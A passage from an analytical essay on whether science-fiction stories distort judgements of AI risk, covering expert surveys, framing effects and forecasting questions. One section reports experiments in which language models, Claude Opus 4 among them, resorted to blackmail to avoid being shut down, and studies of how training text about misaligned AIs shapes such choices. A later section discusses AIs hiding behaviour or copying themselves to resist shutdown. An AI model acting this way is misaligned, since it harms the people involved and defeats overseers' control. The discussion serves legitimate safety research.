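Most of the students described disasters fluently but struggled to describe a good future in any detail. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap". Yet most of the students thought the disasters in films were unlikely, or put them 100 to 200 years away. They usually thought that films exaggerate real problems, and only six called science fiction entirely unrealistic. The interviews therefore count against the simplest account of availability, in which whatever is easy to picture seems likely. They can't show what the students would have expected if they had grown up without robot films.

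A few students reacted against the gloom of the films and became more optimistic about AI. Vicsek and Pinter call this a boomerang effect and suggest that people may dismiss real concerns because they resemble film plots. This is the closest these studies come to evidence of guilt by association, but it rests on a few interviews, and the suggestion about dismissed concerns is their inference.

All these participants were students or members of the public. Experts may be less susceptible because they know more about real AI systems, or more susceptible because many of them love science fiction. For *What AI researchers read*, Dillon and Schaffer-Goddard interviewed twenty AI researchers in the United Kingdom about their leisure reading. They found that literature plays a role in what researchers study, why they chose the career, how they form communities, how they explain their work, how they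 think about ethics and how they picture future societies. The interviews did not measure whether fiction makes researchers' forecasts worse. None of these studies measured experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, or compared the estimates of experts who had just seen a film with those of experts who had not.

### What fiction is good for

Experts who mention novels are not necessarily making a mistake. Drezner points out that anyone trying to understand how a new technology might end the world has few real cases for comparison, so even AI experts use fictional ones. The investor Ian Hogarth, for example, referred to both *Jurassic Park* and dangerous virus research in an essay warning about the race to build "God-like AI".

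A story can draw an expert's attention to a possibility they had never considered. A novel about a machine that follows its instructions perfectly and ruins everyone's life may show a reader that obedience and safety are different things. If the reader's estimate of AI risk then rises, the rise need not be a bias, because the reader has learned an argument that a plain summary would have taught just as well. But if the new estimate seems too high once the story is restated plainly, the reader was probably responding to the storytelling.

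Reading many different stories may also distort an expert's judgement less than remembering one. An expert who knows a dozen incompatible fictional futures is less likely to assume that *The Terminator* and business as usual are the only two options. But the expert still shouldn't treat the number of evil machines in those stories as evidence about real AI if the plots all needed a villain.

### When stories shape the machines

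Stories about AI can be evidence about real AI systems in one respect, because developers use them as training data. Language models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, first learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, including novels, plot summaries and arguments about robots. If a model learns that threatened AIs in stories fight back, it may continue the pattern when someone puts it in a similar situation. The story would then be evidence because it helped to cause the behaviour, even if its author foresaw nothing.

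Anthropic has used this to explain a well-known result in AI safety. In a fictional test scenario, a model working for a company learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Many models tried to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. Anthropic considered whether its later training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, but concluded that the behaviour came mostly from the original training text and that later training had failed to remove it.

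Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) say in *Teaching Claude Why* that the model "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, and treated the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that it was falling back on a general idea of how AIs behave. When the researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's intended character and new stories about well-behaved AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the model can't simply have memorised the right answer.

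This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that bad stories caused the blackmail, because a remedy can work without removing the cause. Kutasov and colleagues got a large improvement without any stories, by training a model on conversations in which it advised people about their own ethical dilemmas. They did not test the effect of removing the stories about evil AIs. Even so, The Next Web (2026) quotes Anthropic's researchers as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil", without the words "most likely".

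Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, did try removing the text. They trained small language models from scratch on different collections of documents, then gave them thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. The scenarios came from articles about AI safety or from textbooks. For some models, they added artificial documents to the training data about AIs behaving well or badly, based only on the scenarios from articles.

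| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

What models read about AI clearly affected their choices, but the experiment doesn't show that fiction caused this. The filter removed news and safety research as well as fiction about AIs such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, so experts' own warnings may have contributed to the misaligned choices. Adding documents about misaligned AIs had a small effect on the article scenarios and none on the textbook ones. Tice and colleagues also tried improving the models with fiction alone, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but this worked much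 less well than short factual-sounding documents. They suggest that too much of a novel is scenery and plot, or that their models were too small to apply the lesson elsewhere.

Stories can influence a model even when they contain no AI. *Story Imprinting* (2026) further trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 short stories about people asking for advice. In 100 of the stories, a helpful character responded to an insult by giving subtly harmful advice. The trained model then gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with users who insulted it, and in none with users who stayed polite. When the training stories contained no harmful advice, the rate with insulting users was 0.9%.

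In another experiment, a model was trained on stories in which helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. The model mostly picked up the habit of talking about bees. The researchers concluded that a model learns more from characters who resemble the assistant it already plays. By that logic, HAL, who is polite and helpful before he turns on the crew, could be a worse influence than the Terminator, although the experiment included neither of them. The experiment also used many very similar stories close together, whereas in ordinary training, stories about robot villains are scattered among everything else on the internet.

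These experiments affect how both sides should read the blackmail result. An expert who dismisses it because it sounds like a film overlooks that the model may have learned blackmail from fiction, and that this would harm the victim just as much. An expert who cites it as proof that any system with a goal will resist being shut down has to explain why the model wasn't just following a familiar plot. If models are copying stories, changing the stories they are trained on should change their behaviour. If they resist because a system that is switched off can't finish its task, they should do so even if they have never read about a robot. Tice and colleagues trained models with most text about AI removed, and these still chose the misaligned action in 31% of the article scenarios. But they were small models picking between two written options, so some of those choices may have been little better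 than guesses.

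## Objections to science-fiction plots and objections to the risk arguments

In a University College London survey, one AI researcher wrote that they were not worried about rogue superintelligence "in a HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario", but about how people use much stupider systems. Skynet is the military computer network that attacks humanity in *The Terminator*. Another complained that people see AI as evil in itself, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) quotes both answers as examples.

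Each of these researchers may have studied the risk argument and found it weak, or may have thought only about the films. An expert who has rejected only a film's plot has told us very little about the risk.

### How to sort an objection

Four steps help to tell the two apart:

1. Write down the objection in the expert's own words.
2. Name the claim it denies.
3. Ask whether any published argument for AI risk needs that claim.
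4. If none does, restate the objection against the nearest premise that an argument does need, and see whether it still has force.

The third step requires knowing what worried people argue. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the arguments about AI from 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's interview podcast. Their catalogue contains 115 arguments that AI threatens human existence. The largest group consists of 14 arguments that a very capable system will pursue goals that conflict with human welfare, and will protect itself and gather resources along the way. Only four follow the pattern of Skynet or Frankenstein's monster, in which the creation turns hostile and attacks its makers. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and the language models often had to supply premises that a speaker had left unstated. Still, the catalogue is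 useful for checking whether anyone makes the claim that a sceptic is denying.

The fourth step is there because a badly worded objection may contain a good one. The table applies the procedure to five familiar story tropes.

| Trope | Premise it resembles | Objection restated against that premise | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine becomes conscious | The system can plan and act effectively | Nothing can carry out long plans without being conscious | Little, unless the expert can say why |
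| It hates humanity | It pursues goals nobody intended | A system without hatred would have no reason to harm people | Little |
| It has a robot body | It can affect the physical world | Software can't keep power stations and factories running without people | Some, mainly against extinction |
| It wakes up suddenly | Its abilities outrun people's checks on it | Progress will be slow enough for people to find and fix the faults | A lot |
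| Someone can simply unplug it | People are unable to stop it | People will notice in time, agree to act and reach every copy | A lot, if the expert can say how |

Consciousness is the easiest of these to set aside, because the risk argument is about what a system does. A chess program can beat a grandmaster whether or not it feels anything. Five of the podcast arguments explicitly allow for a dangerous AI that is not conscious, has no body or is otherwise unlike a human mind.

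The objection that AI has no body is stronger than it sounds. Software can do harm without a body by paying people or deceiving them, as the agent in Christiano's story did when it invented a second persona, but somebody still has to maintain the power stations. One podcast guest argued that an AI that brought down civilisation would stop working too, and that some humans would survive. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that AI would cause extinction, but a weaker objection to the claim that it would take over, because a system in control could keep people at work.

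Objections to sudden awakening are harder to classify, because some risk arguments need a rapid jump in ability and others don't. Koçak and colleagues compare LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with countermeasures developing alongside it, while Yampolskiy thinks there may be no second chance after a failure. So an expert who says "it won't happen overnight" may be rejecting a film plot or making LeCun's argument.

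"Just unplug it" denies a premise that the risk argument needs, so it does not need restating, but it does need more detail. A company may not want to switch off a system that runs its business, and a system that could foresee a shutdown might hide its behaviour or copy itself elsewhere. To make this a serious objection, an expert would need to explain how people would detect the problem and who would have the authority to cut the power.

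A worried expert can apply the same steps to a fear, for example by replacing a machine that resents its makers with one whose goals conflict with theirs.

### Hatred

Take the objection "AI won't wipe us out, because machines can't hate." It denies that AI systems will come to hate people.

The main risk arguments don't depend on that claim. Yudkowsky addressed it in a 2018 conversation with the writer Sam Harris, which skluug, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes. Yudkowsky said the worry was that a system would pursue a goal people had given it by mistake and, through ordinary cause and effect, people would get hurt. He said nobody sensible on his side imagined computers breaking the laws of physics to acquire a desire to hurt people.

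The nearest premise, then, is that a system with unintended goals might harm people. Applied to this premise, the objection becomes "a system that doesn't hate us would have no reason to harm us". That isn't true even of humans. A farmer who ploughs a field kills the voles in it without having anything against them. A powerful system could harm people in the same way if its goals required land, electricity or freedom from interruption. The objection fails because it rules out only hatred as a motive, while the worried experts had in mind harm done in pursuit of other goals.

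A sceptic can still argue that an indifferent AI would leave people alone, but would have to show that the AI would want nothing people need and would have no reason to treat them as a threat. The absence of hatred does not support either claim. Three of the podcast arguments resemble the sceptic's, including one that advanced AIs would lose interest in humans and deal mainly with each other.

### The drive for power

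Another common objection is that worried experts assume machines will seek power because people do. On this view, humans seek dominance because it helped their ancestors leave descendants. Nobody bred AI systems that way, so there is little reason to expect them to want to rule anyone. Six of the podcast arguments for optimism are versions of this objection.

As worded, the objection also denies something the risk argument doesn't need. Power-seeking in the technical sense is only a means to other ends, as money was for the hospital builder and the casino builder. Researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for this overlap between the subgoals of very different systems. The restated objection is that real AI systems won't seek dangerous amounts of power even as a means.

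This objection still applies to the risk argument. Someone building a hospital needs money, but she applies for a loan instead of robbing a bank. Showing that power would help a system reach its goal doesn't show that the system will try to seize it. Its goals would also have to extend far enough into the future for power to be useful, it would have to predict that the attempt would succeed, and its training must not have taught it to rule out such plans. A program that answers one question and then stops may meet none of these conditions.

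The claim that most possible goals have no place for humans, which is the basis of the largest group of podcast arguments, doesn't help much either, because developers don't pick goals at random. Most possible arrangements of bricks are not houses, but builders still build houses. A worried expert can reply that a builder can look at the house, whereas a developer sees only a system's behaviour, and a system whose goal is high ratings may behave just like one whose goal is to help. The expert can add that training a system to finish long tasks may reward it for avoiding interruptions, so it could acquire something like a survival instinct without evolution. These are good reasons to think the premise may be true, but they don't establish how likely it is, which was the sceptic's question.

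Many AI researchers share the sceptic's doubt. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems in 2043 would have each of 11 traits. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance. But in a smaller survey by Severin Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 51% of the experts agreed that drives for self-preservation and control "will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs". The word "spontaneously" makes that statement uncomfortably similar to the film. The two results are compatible, because the second question set no date and covered self-preservation as well as control.

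The two sides agree on more here than they may realise. In one of the pessimistic podcast arguments, AI will not automatically have the instincts that evolution gave to people, and self-preservation will depend on how people design the system. The two sides still disagree about whether designers can reliably choose what a system ends up wanting, or whether its motives will emerge from training in ways designers can't foresee. Koçak and colleagues call this "Design versus Emergence" and consider it the central tension in the debate about existential risk.

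They reached that view by pairing optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looking for the root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the two speakers settled everything else. On average, 40% of these were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values. In 82% of the pairs the conclusions contradicted each other, whereas we might expect the two sides to argue about different claims if sceptics were mostly rejecting science-fiction plots.

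The analysis is limited as evidence about bias because it covers only the reasons people gave in public, which may not be why they hold their views. A guest who found AI takeover absurd from the start and thought of the point about evolution afterwards would look the same in the analysis as one who began with that point.

### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

According to skluug, the argument for AI risk has the same outline as *The Terminator*. In both, people build an AI that is more powerful than they are and doesn't share their goals. People who explain AI risk to the public often begin by saying that it is nothing like the film, and skluug argues that this misleads people.

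Some of the denials also get the film wrong. The journalist Kelsey Piper told a podcast that AI risk doesn't look much like *The Terminator*, and mocked stories in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity". But Skynet doesn't act out of loathing. In the first film a character explains that it "saw all people as a threat", and in the second it fights back when its operators panic and try to shut it down. HAL turns on his crew after they discuss disconnecting him, because he thinks this would endanger the mission. HAL is the better example of instrumental convergence because we know his goal, whereas the lines about Skynet explain why it attacks but not what goal its survival would serve.

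Christiano has accepted part of the comparison with *The Terminator*. The journalist Dylan Matthews used two of Christiano's scenarios in a Vox article arguing that an AI disaster would not look like the film. In one, AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. Christiano replied that he had meant to include control of the military, and that this scenario "really is more like Terminator".

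skluug is right that honesty favours admitting the likeness. Someone who asks whether AI risk is like the film usually wants to know whether machines might kill everyone, and doesn't care about the time travel. A worried expert who says no, and then describes machines killing everyone, will seem either confused or evasive. skluug suspects that many experts say no because people find the film silly and they don't want to seem silly themselves. That would be choosing an answer for its effect on the audience, which is a bad habit in someone whose probabilities we want to rely on.

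The comparison is a poor argument for the risk, though. skluug writes that people tell stories about AI turning on humanity because AI might really do so, but writers need villains and would tell such stories even if there were no real danger. The two-part outline also has very little detail. "AI may become more powerful than us and may not share our goals" is consistent with an estimate of 0.1% or 60%, and it does not address whether people could stop such an AI.

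An unqualified yes also has a drawback, because the listener then starts from the film's plot. In it, Skynet goes online on 4 August 1997, becomes self-aware on 29 August, and then fights a fairly even war with humans. skluug concedes that a war with a real superintelligence might not be even, so the truth could be "worse than Terminator". A more accurate short answer would be that the danger is the same and the motive is similar, but nobody expects time travel and experts disagree about the speed.

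### What experts know and what they reject

Grace and colleagues asked 671 AI researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. More than half thought they largely were, with 44% answering "to a large extent" and 11% "almost entirely".

The same survey included questions about an argument by Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook. Russell argues that a very capable system may do exactly what people tell it and still not give them what they wanted. Of the researchers who saw a summary of this argument, 41% said it pointed to a very important problem, and another 13% placed the problem among the most important in the field.

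These results are compatible. A doctor can think that most patients' fears about vaccines are confused and still take one rare side effect seriously. If the groups who answered the two questions were alike, at least 9% of researchers must hold both views, because 55% and 54% add up to 109%. The 55% also isn't evidence that researchers blame films, since the question was about future risks in general, which could include unemployment and fake news, and didn't specify whose concerns it meant. Researchers can also call Russell's problem important without predicting a catastrophe, and most respondents did not think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI.

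Severin Field tested whether experts know the ideas they reject. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. Of these, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, and 21% said they knew it well or fairly well. More of them knew about the broader problem of alignment, or how to avoid building misaligned systems, but 33% still knew at most its name.

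Experts who knew these ideas also tended to be more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Severin Field concludes that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it, and suggests that cartoonish public portrayals of the risk, such as *The Terminator*, may be partly to blame.

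That conclusion goes further than his evidence. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may have come before the knowledge. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, who would produce some of the pattern by themselves. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was also weak, at 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. An expert can also know an idea without knowing its name. Half of the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, although most were unfamiliar with the term for a leading argument that it would.

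An experiment in the survey counts against the conclusion. Severin Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four texts, including an essay by Russell on this argument and an ordinary news story about AI that did not mention existential risk. If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's essay should have made people noticeably more worried than the news story did. The changes were small and not statistically significant. Only 87 people remained at that stage, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and five minutes of reading may be too little to change anyone's mind.

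When Severin Field asked experts for the top misconception about catastrophic AI risk, one named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". This expert rejected two film tropes but disputed none of the premises of the risk argument. Another expert directly defended one of those premises by naming as a misconception the idea that people can turn off AIs that behave badly.

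The two answers from University College London also differ in whether they suggest a real objection to the risk arguments. The researcher who mentioned HAL and Skynet was comparing dangers and worried more about human misuse, which is compatible with thinking a takeover possible. The one who mentioned a "sci-fi movie" went on to say that people should understand roughly how AI works, as they should with a washing machine. That comparison suggests the objection that AI is an appliance with no goals of its own. In Severin Field's survey, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives.

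### Three public dismissals

In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, warned policymakers against acting on a future that is "just not true — it's science fiction", according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). He called the end of humanity "complete nonsense" and used the same words about the prediction that AI will destroy half of American jobs. These remarks fail at the second step, because they deny conclusions without saying which premise is wrong. Mass unemployment is not a typical science-fiction plot, so by "science fiction" Huang seems to mean "false". The closest he came to giving a reason was to say that governments should not restrict a technology because of scenarios that have not materialised. That view about how much evidence a policy needs has some force against costly rules, but it can't show that a catastrophe is unlikely, since nobody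 could observe human extinction before it happened.

Another of Huang's remarks is easier to classify because it denies a claim about capability. TechRadar quoted him as saying, "I don't see any researchers having any reasonable ability to create god AI," meaning a system with a comprehensive grasp of language, molecules, proteins and physics. The risk argument doesn't need a system that capable, because an AI doesn't have to understand everything to escape human control. It would be a serious objection that nobody can build an AI capable enough to defeat people's efforts to stop it, but Huang's point about complete knowledge gives that objection little support.

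David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said of the danger from AI, "It's not the Terminator; it's 1984." Analytics Insight explains that he meant a future of constant surveillance and official control over what counts as true. Sacks ranked this danger above an AI takeover, and his ranking could be correct even if the chance of a takeover were 20%. His fear that AI will help a few people control everyone else also appears in seven of the pessimistic podcast arguments. George Orwell's novel is no better evidence than James Cameron's film, so Sacks would need other support for his scenario.

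### When "that's only the film version" is an evasion

Experts who worry about AI risk can misuse the distinction between objections to science-fiction plots and objections to the risk arguments. They can answer any objection by saying that it applies only to the film version of the argument, without ever stating the proper version. This reply is also sometimes false. Four of the podcast arguments did describe a hostile uprising, so a critic who attacks that idea is responding to an argument that people have made.

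An expert who makes this reply should therefore name the premise that the real argument uses instead, restate the objection against that premise, and answer it. This takes a minute for the objection about hatred but much longer for the one about the drive for power, and an expert who treats the two alike is using the weakness of the first to avoid the second. Telling critics to read the literature also avoids their objection if the literature doesn't settle it.

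The expert should also stick to one version of the risk argument. It is unfair to describe a sudden takeover when asking for attention, switch to slow and undramatic failures when a critic objects to the suddenness, and return to the sudden takeover afterward.

Changing the version of the argument can also change the probability. In the earlier example, an expert gave each of three steps a 50% chance, which made 12.5% overall. Suppose the expert chose 50% for the last step, in which people can't stop the AI, after imagining a system that becomes dangerous overnight. If the expert now says that the argument never needed a sudden awakening, people have years to notice the problem, and the chance that they fail might drop to 20%. The total would then be 5%, so the expert can't answer the critic with the gradual version and still quote 12.5%.

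## Asking the same question in different words

Rewording the question is one way to check whether an expert has judged the argument for AI risk or only a film plot that it resembles. An estimate based on the argument's premises should stay about the same when the question is reworded without changing those premises.

In a framing-variation test, the researcher writes two or more versions of a question that ought to get the same answer, and randomly assigns each person one of them. If the groups are large enough, they will be about equally worried and well informed beforehand, so any big difference in their answers probably comes from the wording.

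Without random assignment, the effect of wording is hard to separate from other differences between surveys. The organisers of a Harvard event on AI risk borrowed a question from Grace and colleagues, whose respondents had given a median answer of 5%. The Harvard audience's median fell in the 40% to 60% range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists several likely reasons: the audience had chosen to attend, the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question and offered ranges instead of a blank box, and AI had advanced for more than two years. Nobody can tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

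The same problem affects comparisons over time. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, only 35% of researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two results are not directly comparable, because a researcher can favour a slowdown without being most optimistic about one.

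Most framing-variation tests give each wording to a different group of people, which can show that the wording changed the group's answers but not which people it affected. A researcher could find out by giving both versions to each person, but people remember their first answer and repeat it to look consistent. Waiting a few weeks between versions helps them forget, but it also gives them time to change their minds for good reasons.

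The weak point of any such test is the assumption that all versions of a question should get the same answer. "95% fat-free" and "5% fat" describe the same yoghurt, but rewording a question about AI often changes the event it describes, in which case people are right to answer differently. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking about two events, one of which is a special case of the other. The answers needn't match, but a consistent expert would not rate the special case as more likely than the general one.

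### Three questions about extinction

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran its survey in October 2023, and Grace and colleagues published the full paper two years later. They asked each researcher one of three questions about catastrophe, and the project's *FAQ* reproduces the exact wordings.

| Cause and period in the question | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
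|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

In all three, the outcome was human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

People losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe, so the second median should not be higher than the first. The researchers may have made the same mistake as the analysts, because naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. Or some may have misread the second question as "if people can't control AI, how likely is it that this will lead to extinction?" The right answer to that could easily be higher.

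The difference is also smaller than a doubled median suggests. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from one to the other once half the group says 10% or more. The share who said 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%, and two groups of this size would differ by that much about one time in ten even if the wording had no effect. But the 2022 survey, with about 150 people per question, produced the same medians of 5% and 10%, so the pattern may be real.

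A catastrophe within 100 years is less likely than one at any time, and, as expected, fewer researchers gave it a probability of at least 10%.

So the 5% does not depend on one particular phrase. AI Impacts reports that the median was also 5% among researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which rebuts the charge that people worried about AI dominated the survey. Another possible explanation for the matching medians is that many researchers say 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out". Asking for odds instead of percentages has changed the public's estimates far more than any of these rewordings changed the researchers'.

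The comparison is a weak test for absurdity bias. All three wordings sound equally serious and about equally strange, so an expert who found the idea ridiculous would have found it ridiculous in every version.

### Tasks and occupations

Wording greatly changed forecasts of when AI will match people at everything. Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 others the same question about every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations.

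These dates are in the wrong order. A machine that can do every task can do everything a surgeon does at work, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Patients' preference for a human surgeon should not explain the gap, because in both questions researchers were asked to ignore any advantage of simply being human, and to consider what was feasible rather than what people would adopt. The gap exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys too.

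The questions differed in more than one word. Only the tasks group had to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which should make its dates earlier. The occupations group had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just tried to think of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating all jobs. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap.

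The result is also consistent with absurdity bias, since "every job" arguably sounds more outlandish than "every task". But it is consistent with the search for the hardest job too, so it doesn't favour either explanation. A fairer test would give both groups the same assumption and the same warm-up questions, and change only the noun.

A third method gave dates close to those for tasks. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median area would reach human-level performance in 19 years. The direct forecasts were 24 years for tasks and 93 for occupations. This suggests that the occupations question drew unusual answers, though it doesn't show that the earlier date is correct, because a steady rate is itself a guess.

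### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

Grace and colleagues also asked for the forecast in two ways. Some researchers saw three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and said how many years it would take to reach each. Others saw three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave a probability for each. Machines that can do every task reached a 50% chance after 17 years in the first group's answers and after 34 years in the second group's.

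This comparison is cleaner than the one between tasks and occupations, because a consistent forecaster could answer either version of the question from the same beliefs. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance within 17 years should say 50% when asked about 17 years. Anchoring may explain part of the gap, because a researcher who sees "50 years" on the page may take it as a hint about how long such things take.

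Part of the difference may also come from the calculation. A researcher in the fixed-years group might answer 10%, 20% and 40%, without giving a date for 50%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, so in such a case the 50% date comes from the fitted curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls.

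If wording can double a forecast, 2047 is too imprecise a date to plan around. Changes between surveys are more trustworthy, because a distortion that stays the same each year mostly cancels out. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for tasks moved from 2060 to 2047, and the date for occupations from 2164 to 2116. Even the slower 34-year forecast from 2023 was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years from 2022.

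AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought", presents a newer round of the survey, from 2024. The 2023 forecasts are now out of date, though they still show how much the wording matters.

### The greatest worry and the probability

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked AI researchers a very different question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published papers and analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer to this question, only 3.4% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the focus on "long-term, speculative risks" in AI safety.

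This 3% is a share of people and the 5% median is a probability, so both surveys can be right. If every researcher thought AI had a 5% chance of causing extinction but worried more about misinformation, the surveys would report a median of 5% and a share of 0%. People also worry about things that are near or almost certain. For example, few homeowners would name fire as their biggest worry about their house, but most of them buy insurance against it.

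The 3.4% is also low partly because the team sorted the answers into 51 categories, with up to three categories per answer. "Alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were all separate categories. Together with the 3.4%, they come to at most 12%, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, the largest single category. That is still a small minority, so most researchers' first thought is of something other than a takeover.

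Where the two surveys overlap, their results agree quite well. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of 11 possible harms deserved. False information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. When the London team gave researchers a list of harms to choose from, disinformation was among the top three.

Each question biases the answers in its own way. People answer an open question with whatever comes to mind first, which favours dangers that were in the news that week. A direct question about extinction makes people consider something they might never have thought of and give a number for it. Neither question shows how a researcher arrived at the answer.

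O'Donovan and colleagues complain that AI Impacts, which focuses on existential risk, treated researchers as having special insight into the future. They argue that asking researchers for probabilities "sheds very little light on diversity or uncertainty" and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. AI Impacts grants that the forecasts are unreliable guesses, but values them mainly as evidence against the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried. Rough numbers are enough for that purpose. The complaint about diversity seems overstated, since the probabilities in the 2023 survey varied enormously, but researchers indeed had no way to answer that the question itself was wrong.

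AI Impacts objected in turn that only 4% of the people the London team contacted ended up in the results, compared with 15% in its own survey, and that the team dropped 20% of the completed surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. Their final sample of 4,260 is indeed about 4% of the people they emailed. They kept only respondents who had ticked a consent box, which may explain why the 20% were dropped.

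AI Impacts also complained that the team had not explained whom it surveyed, but the March 2026 paper has since explained this. The stronger objection is that the paper reports no attempt to measure how respondents differed from people who didn't respond. AI Impacts paid respondents and kept its invitation vague to reduce such differences, and it compared the two groups afterwards.

### Predicted votes that became probabilities

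A question can also fail because respondents, and even the people who wrote it, lose track of what it means. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) is the Forecasting Research Institute's white paper on its standing panel of experts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030, and the paper originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

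Yarrow Bouchard, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum, objected first that the slow scenario was not slow. In it, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that would take a person eight hours, and robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Bouchard put the chance of all this happening by 2030 at well below 0.1%. That estimate now looks too low for programming, where AI agents often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day. Even in 2025, some people told the institute that AI had already reached the slow scenario.

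The objection to the scale is still sound. If the lowest of three options includes household robots, respondents learn that household robots count as slow progress and may adjust their idea of normal progress to match. One of the paper's researchers replied that panellists only had to choose the best match, so someone who expected almost nothing to happen could still pick "slow". That is a fair defence of the option, but it doesn't rule out anchoring. The institute could test for anchoring by offering a random half of the panel a fourth scenario with hardly any progress and seeing whether that half gives lower forecasts for rapid progress.

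The second objection was more damaging. The panel had not given probabilities at all. The question was what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario, looking back from the end of 2030. The pseudonymous forum writer titotal explained why this matters. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. Her best prediction of the vote is:

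0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

Under the same assumptions, an expert who predicted the published figure, that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance. If she instead thought the panel would always be unanimous and right, she would give it a 23% chance. We can't tell from her predicted vote share which of these she believes, just as predicting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

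It is also unclear whether the panellists answered the question they were given. The question ran to three and a half pages, mostly describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster admitted giving a plain probability instead. The published figure is probably a mixture of the two kinds of answer.

After the criticism, the institute corrected the text to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the question itself, saying they can score it in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". They also pointed out that their main findings rested on other evidence, and titotal accepts this, since the dispute concerned one question out of 18. He suggests asking for the plain probability as well, and using the predicted vote only for scoring.

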